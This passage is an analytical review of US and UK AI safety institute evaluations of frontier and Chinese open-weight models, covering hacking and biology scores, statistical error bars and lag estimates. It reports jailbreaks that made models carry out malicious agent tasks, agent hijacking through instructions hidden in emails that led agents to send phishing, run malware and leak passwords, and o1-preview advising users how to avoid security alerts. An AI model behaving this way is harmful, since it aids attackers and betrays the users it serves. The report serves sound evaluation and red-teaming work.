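As in May, the UK institute used harmless questions to check whether the jailbreak made answers worse. On graduate-level science questions, the upgraded Sonnet's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

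The institute also tested the model as an agent, using tasks from AgentHarm, a set it had developed with the security company Gray Swan AI. In each task, the agent has to use several simulated tools to do something malicious. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes as well as on whether it refuses. A simple jailbreak raised the upgraded Sonnet's average score from 5.8% to 70.6%. The simulated tools made the tasks easier than real crimes would be, so the score is better evidence that the model would take harmful steps than that a real attack would work.

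The US institute used another language model to grade the helpfulness of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to HarmBench requests from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, the score for refusals and useless replies. With any of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. Staff checked the grading against 50 answers they had marked by hand, using intuition rather than agreed criteria. The grading model gave the same mark in 32 cases and came within one point in 47. That is good enough to separate useful answers from refusals, but less reliable for telling a 4 from a 5.

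The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors from extracting responses to malicious queries". The evidence supports this well. The two institutes graded answers in different ways and reached the same result, and the gap between the results for ordinary and jailbroken requests was far too large to be chance. Their tests were not fully independent, because one of the US institute's four attacks was the UK institute's main attack. Both institutes noted that other public models had similar weaknesses, so the finding doesn't mean that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than its competitors'.

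### Which differences exceed the error bars

The error bars in the technical report show only one standard error either way. If two scores have standard errors a and b, the standard error of the gap between them is √(a² + b²). A gap should be about twice its standard error before a reader takes it as solid evidence of a real difference. The last column below estimates the standard error of the gap from the published scores.

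| Test | Reference model | Upgraded Sonnet's lead (points) | Standard error of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK hacking, non-expert | Older Sonnet | 8 | 9 |
| UK hacking, non-expert exploitation only | Older Sonnet | 23 | 16 |
| UK hacking, apprentice | Older Sonnet | 7 | 18 |
| US hacking, Cybench | o1-preview | −2.5 | 11 |
| US machine-learning tasks | Older Sonnet | 11 | 9 |
| UK software engineering | Older Sonnet | 2 | 15 |
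| UK general reasoning | GPT-4o | 12 | 17 |
| UK hacking, non-expert | GPT-4o | 38 | 11 |
| UK hacking, apprentice | GPT-4o | 36 | 13 |

Of the differences between the models, only the two leads over GPT-4o in hacking are more than twice their standard error, and the scaffolds gave the Sonnets an advantage. The UK institute reported that the upgraded Sonnet was better than the older one at exploiting vulnerabilities, but two equally capable models would differ by that much about one time in seven by chance.

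These estimates are probably somewhat too large because the models took the same tasks. For general reasoning, comparing the models family by family reduces the standard error from 17 points to about 8, but the 12-point lead is still less than twice that.

The December retest shows more directly how much the scores could change. The upgraded Sonnet rose from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice tasks, of which the UK institute now counted 13 instead of 14. On the machine-learning tasks it fell from 57% to 49%. The US institute had changed that test's limits on messages and running time, and its December table omits one of the nine tasks. But several of these shifts are about as large as the gaps between models that the institutes reported in November.

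Some individual scores changed much more. The older Sonnet's score for speeding up a language model fell from 47% to 3%, and its score on a student essay-grading task rose from 12% to 48%. But on the eight machine-learning tasks that both tables include, the upgraded model's lead grew from 14 points to 19. This makes it more likely that the upgrade improved this skill, even though the November result was inconclusive.

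### What the summary left out

The summary reports that the model solved 36% of the harder apprentice tasks, but not that it solved 90% of the non-expert tasks, which a software engineer without security training might manage. It also omits that the hacking scores were based on ten attempts. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 26.5% with a single attempt, compared with 32.5% with ten.

The results of the hints are also missing, although they are the publication's only evidence about how the model worked with a person on hacking. The problems with the UK institute's software data are missing too, and the scores those problems may have affected appear without a specific warning.

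The summary gives no percentages for the safeguard tests. It states that testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards, which is fair, but it omits the UK institute's judgement about determined actors. It also doesn't explain that the main UK attack was an old one, tuned on the previous model, so a reader can't tell how little new work it took to defeat them.

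## The joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The US and UK institutes published their second joint test on 18 December 2024, a month after the first. It covered o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released on 5 December. In their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes concluded that o1 was largely "on par with the reference models tested", except that it solved additional hacking challenges related to cryptography. The reference models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

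The institutes reused most of the capability tests from the Sonnet exercise. The table gives the main scores from the summary and the technical report:

| Test | Attempts per task | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking, Cybench | Ten, one success needed | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| US hacking, Cybench | Average single attempt | 34.5% | 29.8% (upgraded Sonnet) |
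| UK hacking, non-expert | Ten, one success needed | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK hacking, apprentice | Ten, one success needed | 36% or 46% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| US machine-learning tasks | Average single attempt | 48% | 49% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| UK software engineering | Average single attempt | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK machine learning | Average single attempt | 2% | 2% (upgraded Sonnet) |
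| UK general reasoning | Average single attempt | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

"On par" is a loose description of these scores. o1 was 10 points ahead on one hacking test, 11 behind on another and 17 behind in software engineering. Faults in the version the institutes tested may have caused some of the lower scores.

### Faults in the version tested

OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In agent tasks, a command in the wrong format may fail even when the idea behind it is good, and the failed attempt uses up one of the model's limited steps.

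Staff changed the prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found remaining faults, made more repairs using practice tasks and ran all the tests again. US AISI and UK AISI didn't publish how often the faults occurred before or after these repairs, so outsiders can't estimate how many points the agent lost because of the faults.

The institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. They made no claim about any other version, including the one released to customers, which had safeguards that the tested version lacked. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the exercise in one sentence, as a test of "a version of the o1 model", and omits the results.

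The faults would mostly have lowered o1's scores. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that o1 was at least roughly as capable as the reference models, but poor evidence that it was no more capable.

### The ten-point lead on Cybench

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) and the best reference models solved 14 each (35%). Each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Judged by the error bars alone, the result is very weak evidence that o1 is better at these tasks than the best reference models.

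That reading doesn't account for all the models having taken the same 40 tasks. o1 solved every task that any reference model solved. Compared with either of the models that solved 14, it solved the same 14 tasks and four more, and failed the same 22. Their results match on 36 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other four.

If the two models were equally capable, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all four favour the same model is:

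p = 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125

The factor of two is there because either model could have been the lucky one. The unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.36, so pairing makes the evidence for o1 considerably stronger. It still falls short of the usual standard of 0.05. With five tasks to none, p would be about 0.06, and with six to none about 0.03, so o1 would have needed two more wins. (Dividing the gap by its paired standard error would make it look just significant, but that method is unreliable with only four disagreements.)

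The cryptography exception in the headline depends on three of the four tasks. o1 solved "Permuted" in all ten attempts, "Partial Tenacity" in three and "noisy-crc" in only one. It could easily have failed "noisy-crc" in a rerun, which would have left two extra tasks instead of three. The "Permuted" result is much harder to attribute to luck, since none of the four reference models solved that task even once. o1 solved six of the 15 cryptography tasks, while the reference models between them solved three. An improvement in cryptography is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

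o1 didn't solve harder tasks than earlier models had, at least as measured by human solving times. The hardest task it solved had taken the first human team 75 minutes, the same limit as in November. But o1 solved that task in all ten attempts, and it kept solving new tasks late in its 100-message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress. A longer allowance might have widened its lead.

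Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that protects government networks, also read transcripts of the Cybench attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models' strengths might mean for real attacks. This could have been the most useful part of the exercise, because the number of tasks solved doesn't show whether a model works like a competent intruder. The institutes said that the review took place but didn't publish any of the opinions.

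### The UK institute's hacking tasks

o1 did worse on the UK institute's tasks than on Cybench. If the non-expert level still had 29 tasks, as in November, then o1 solved 23 and the upgraded Sonnet 26. The institute considered such differences to be within the margin of error.

The technical report gives two scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks. The score is 46% in the overview, the same as the upgraded Sonnet's, but 36% in the results section and in the public summary. The institute counted 13 tasks at this level. Six successes out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of successes gives 36%, since five is 38% and four is 31%.

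The most likely explanation is a copying error. o1 scored 36% on the apprentice tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities, and someone may have used that figure for the whole apprentice level. If so, the ten-point deficit in the public summary didn't exist. Even if the true score was five out of 13, o1 was only one task behind.

The operating system tasks have a similar problem. The report gives three models a Pass@10 of 60% on three apprentice tasks, although the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

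The public summary also omits a finding about evading detection. In separate tests, o1-preview warned users when a technique it recommended might set off security alerts, and advised them on how to avoid this. The UK institute thought o1 could probably do the same, but didn't report testing this directly. Such advice could matter more to an attacker on a monitored network than a small difference in the model's exercise scores.

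The suite had only two expert-level tasks, and the institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. According to AISI, models began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025.

### Biology with and without tools

The US institute gave o1 the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions it had given the upgraded Sonnet, and the UK institute again withheld its biology findings. Without tools, o1 scored below human experts on every set except the one about tables in research papers, where its score was similar to theirs.

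With a Python interpreter and biology software, o1 improved markedly on the DNA and protein sequence questions and approached the experts' score, which the upgraded Sonnet had slightly exceeded in November. The software made little difference to o1's single answers about cloning.

The institute then had o1 answer each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most common answer. With this method and tools, o1 matched the experts. A user could also do this, because choosing the most common answer doesn't require knowing the correct one. Pass@20 would be less realistic, because a novice might be unable to recognise the one right answer among 20. The institute didn't try the method on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

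It also checked how much the multiple-choice format helped models. Staff rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply the answer. Scores generally fell, except on questions about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a sequence into.

Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For instance, it gave the length of a copied piece of DNA as 380 units when the answer was 379. In the original multiple-choice format, a model that calculated 380 could pick 379, so that format probably overstated the models' precision. An error of one unit in a length estimate may do no harm in some laboratory tasks.

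The public summary mentions the improvement from tools and states that o1 was comparable to the best reference models, but it leaves out the comparison with human experts.

### Software and general reasoning

o1's largest deficit was in the UK institute's software tasks, where it scored 50% and the upgraded Sonnet 67%. One family of tasks, "Bugged Tools", accounts for a good part of it. The model has to complete simple tasks using external tools, some of which are faulty, and give a correct answer even when the tool doesn't. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview.

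o1-preview came from the same developer and did well on these tasks, so o1's low score may say more about the early version's trouble with tools than about its reasoning. Without this family, the software averages would be 54% for o1 and 66% for the upgraded Sonnet, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 12.

The institute had also prepared its software agent by running practice tasks on the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o. This may have put o1 at a further disadvantage, although staff later made some fixes for o1. Compared family by family, the 17-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it has stronger statistical support than the lead on Cybench. But that doesn't show that the gap came from ability rather than from the faults.

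With ten attempts at each task, the two models' software scores were much closer, at about 87% and 93%. The pattern was similar on the US institute's machine-learning tasks. o1 averaged 48% across all attempts, but its best attempt at each task averaged 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for the upgraded Sonnet. The early o1 seems to have been able to do much of the work, but not reliably.

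The general-reasoning average, 57% for o1 and 58% for o1-preview, obscures a large improvement on the GAIA benchmark, where o1 had the highest score at all three levels. The second level has 86 questions, many more than most of the agent tests. With three attempts at each question, o1 answered 64% correctly and o1-preview 42%. That gap is about three times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 500 comparisons.

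o1 did worse than o1-preview on some smaller families, which cancelled out this lead. On five questions about spotting another agent's mistakes, for example, it averaged 40% against o1-preview's 80%. Each GAIA level counted as one family, so the 86 questions had no more weight in the average than those five.

GAIA is public, so a newer model may have seen more of its answers in training, and o1's lead on it may overstate the improvement. Still, the statistical evidence for that lead is stronger than for the lead in cryptography, but the summary mentions only the cryptography result.

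### The upgraded Sonnet's scores in November and December

The upgraded Sonnet had not changed between the two exercises, so any difference in its scores must come from chance or from changes to the tests:

| Test | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybench, average single attempt | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| UK hacking, non-expert | 90% | 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice | 36% | 46% |
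| US machine-learning tasks | 57% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 67% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 2% |

The ten-point rise on apprentice tasks is as large as o1's lead on Cybench, but a small change in results could produce it. The model solved five of 14 tasks in November and six of 13 in December. Removing one failed task would have raised the score from 36% to 38%, and solving one more task would then have raised it to 46%.

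The upgraded Sonnet's lower score on the US machine-learning tasks is more likely due to changes to the test than to chance. The December averages cover only eight of the nine tasks, but its score on those eight still fell from 58% to 49%. In November, US AISI and UK AISI let each tool run for up to ten minutes, so an attempt could last as long as ten hours. In December, the US institute ended attempts after two hours of tool use. Most of these tasks require the agent to train models, so the shorter limit could well have reduced its scores.

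The upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 66% to 75% on the six families of software tasks that both reports include. Its overall software score barely changed, at 67%, because in December the UK institute added a seventh family, on which the model scored 21%.

A developer or minister who compared headline scores across reports could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. The institutes avoided most of this problem by retesting the older models alongside o1.

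### No safeguard tests, and no later report as broad

The o1 exercise covered three areas, compared with four for Sonnet, because the institutes dropped the safeguard tests. They gave no reason, but the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release, so attacks on it would have revealed little about how well the public product resisted jailbreaks. The UK institute also left out the experiments with hints.

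The two institutes have not published another joint report of this breadth. UK AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, includes only one later evaluation of a particular model done jointly with CAISI, the US institute: *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only hacking, and it came out a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model. CAISI has published broader evaluations by itself, including one of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

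Another joint report like the one on o1 now looks unlikely. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That September, Kelly relayed reports that the UK institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*).

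## Tests of Chinese and other open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the US institute (by then called CAISI) published at least six assessments of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Chinese developers usually post their models' weights, so CAISI can test the models without an agreement. Three of the six assessments came out after the reported June 2026 order to stop publishing on leading models, so the order evidently didn't cover them.

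### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI began with DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model set off a surge in downloads of Chinese models in early 2025. It compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

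The press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". CAISI listed scores for most of these models that December, when it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
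|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
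| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 was at least 30 points behind the best American model on both hacking benchmarks, but only one point behind on MMLU-Pro.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The press release gives only the ratio, not the rates at which agents were hijacked, and 12% against 1% would be a much smaller practical problem than 60% against 5%.

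With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. But the 8% figure covers only one well-known technique, and a determined attacker would try others, such as the UK institute's, which had worked on most requests to the upgraded Sonnet a year earlier. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse, so the jailbreak result matters less for criminals than for companies that build products on DeepSeek's models. The hijacking result matters for the same companies, because hijacking harms the user.

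DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

### Baselines and politics

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes V3.1 against GPT-5 in hacking. But V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table, losing only on the two that test hacking. It also beat Opus 4 on three. Comparing the best model from each country makes sense for judging which country leads, but a company that wants to run a model on its own servers can't choose GPT-5, so gpt-oss is the more useful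 baseline for it.

The cost comparison has a similar problem. CAISI used GPT-5-mini so that it could compare models of similar ability. But GPT-5-mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5, so its price doesn't show what it costs to get the performance that put American models ahead. Readers could easily conclude that one American model was both better and cheaper.

The wording also differed greatly from that of the 2024 joint reports on Sonnet and o1, which had neutral titles and included warnings that the findings were preliminary and that small gaps might be noise. The title of the DeepSeek press release included "Shortcomings and Risks", and Lutnick called the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and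 limited to the areas tested, a caution the press release omits. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

There is a good case for the tests themselves, because DeepSeek's models were spreading fast and a business deciding whether to let one read its email needed to know how easily outsiders could hijack it. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security in August 2026, argued that governments had tested Chinese models too little, and that the policy community had scrutinized American models while giving China "a free pass". The official also recalled that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. If so, users who adopted R1 in early 2025 did not get a warning that the government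 could have given them.

The press release's political framing is a reason to read it sceptically, but it doesn't show that the 94% compliance rate is wrong. CAISI's later reports are better evidence of whether its tests were slanted, because some of their results favoured Chinese models.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In its December 2025 report, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench and had the highest score of any model on one of the mathematics tests.

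CAISI had also changed its political test. It now measured the share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with, and it asked the questions in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have made it look fairly uncensored. CAISI had enlarged the question set, and it warned readers not to compare these figures with those in the DeepSeek report. It also noted that few people had adopted Kimi, which was downloaded a tenth as often in its first month as R1 had been.

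CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro dealt mainly with how far the model lagged behind American models. DeepSeek's own benchmark results showed it level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them used private questions, so V4 was less likely to have been trained on the answers. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On GPQA, a public science test, they scored 90% and 91%.

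CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well and didn't cost much more per token. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most thorough of the later reports. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released the model in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

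CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. These results show that a Chinese model could do well in CAISI's testing, but not how much better GLM-5.2 was than R1-0528, because CAISI had built a new hijacking test.

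The safeguard results depended heavily on how testers asked for help. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten CAISI tasks that involved building a working exploit and stated no malicious purpose, so an attacker could simply leave out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

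The report's language is closer to that used in 2024. CAISI described the safeguards and security results as "mixed", qualified several conclusions with "probably" and included the developer's claims alongside its own findings. The report contains no statement from a politician.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It later released the weights. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked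 on safeguarded Claude models.

Other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was good at writing exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working one-click attacks, at about $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

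### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The UK and US institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot posted the weights. They called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They used one exploit benchmark and one cyber range, and checked whether the model would help with both.

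The benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution). The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
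|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, average | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder reports the zero for GLM-5.2. The scores alone understate the gap, because Kimi K3 earned nearly a third of the credit on ExploitBench without ever getting full control of a target, which an attacker usually needs.

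Kimi K3 completed the whole cyber range in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

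The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do. With those safeguards on, the American models would give members of the public less help. As Shen noted, the institutes named the Chinese models but withheld the names of the American ones. Without the names and release dates, readers can't work out how many months Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

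CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its chart of overall hacking ability over time based only on ExploitBench, so it gave the model a wider error range than the others. A model that was unusually bad at browser exploits but good at other kinds of hacking would look too weak if it were placed this way.

### How to measure a gap in months

Governments care about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can monitor users and block some requests. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, nobody can recall the model or prevent users from removing its safeguards.

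To compute a lag, testers find the date when the best closed models were as good as the open model is now, and count the months between. The difficulty is in deciding what "as good" means when models have different strengths. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the chance of success is:

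p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

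The published margin of error for V4 was 28 points. The frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 58 a month, so 28 points corresponds to only about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag far more, since DeepSeek's selection gave two months and CAISI's gave eight. The formula also describes a model's ability with a single number, which fits V4 poorly because V4 beat Opus 4.6 by five points on one mathematics test but lost to it by 16 on PortBench.

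UK AISI's first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), used a simpler method. It matched each open-weight model to a closed model with similar results on the same hacking tests and compared their release dates. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks (18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and eight expert). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

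On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute combined these results into an estimated lag of four to seven months. That estimate leaves out V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones, where its lag was probably more than seven months because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. The institute gave less weight to the cyber ranges because it had fewer of them.

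It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported the change as a shrinking gap. There is reasonable evidence that the gap narrowed somewhat, but it is too thin to support a forecast. The two ranges overlap, the newer one rests on two models, and the older one comes from internal tests that outsiders can't check.

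The same study shows how much a cost comparison depends on the baseline. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI had compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini and found much smaller differences, with GPT-5.4 mini sometimes cheaper.

Epoch AI published its own estimate in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the UK figure, which may be partly because the two were counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the result as matching the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. The UK institute counts back from the open model's release. Z.ai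 had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the UK method would give a lag of about four or five months.

| Estimate | Open model | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Almost 7 |
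| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading open models | Overall | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

CAISI and UK AISI agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking skills on short tasks, and the finding is more credible because they used different tasks. Sources agree less about whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that open models lag less in hacking, while Epoch's suggest that they lag more. Lyptus Research estimated the lag in hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In December 2025, UK AISI had put the lag in general ability at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

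A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking by CAISI's measure, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a big jump in ability and came out in April, after the models that GLM-5.2 matched. The UK institute warned in July that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

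By December, the UK institute had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with its weights following in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges with better defences than the old ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held". Neither model completed the institute's hardest range, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. But anyone can now download a model that performs about as well on the new ranges as a leading closed model did in June.

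## The UK Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025

On 18 December 2025, exactly a year after the o1 results, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary AISI released the same day.

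AISI named no models or companies. In May 2024, readers could follow the models labelled Green and Purple from one test to the next, but they can't do this with most charts in the Trends Report. Those charts plot scores against model release dates, from 2022 to October 2025, with a stepped line showing the best score so far.

| Test | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
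| Length of hacking task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report's findings as results of controlled tests, not a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk.

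### Hacking

The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in the third quarter of 2025. Models first averaged above 20% on the easiest level, technical non-expert, in late 2022, and reached the same mark on apprentice tasks two years later.

In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI rates a task as expert if a person would typically need more than ten years' experience to do it. This is a narrow milestone, because one success on one task was enough to reach it. The institute's hacking suite had only two expert-level tasks in December 2024 and eight in July 2026.

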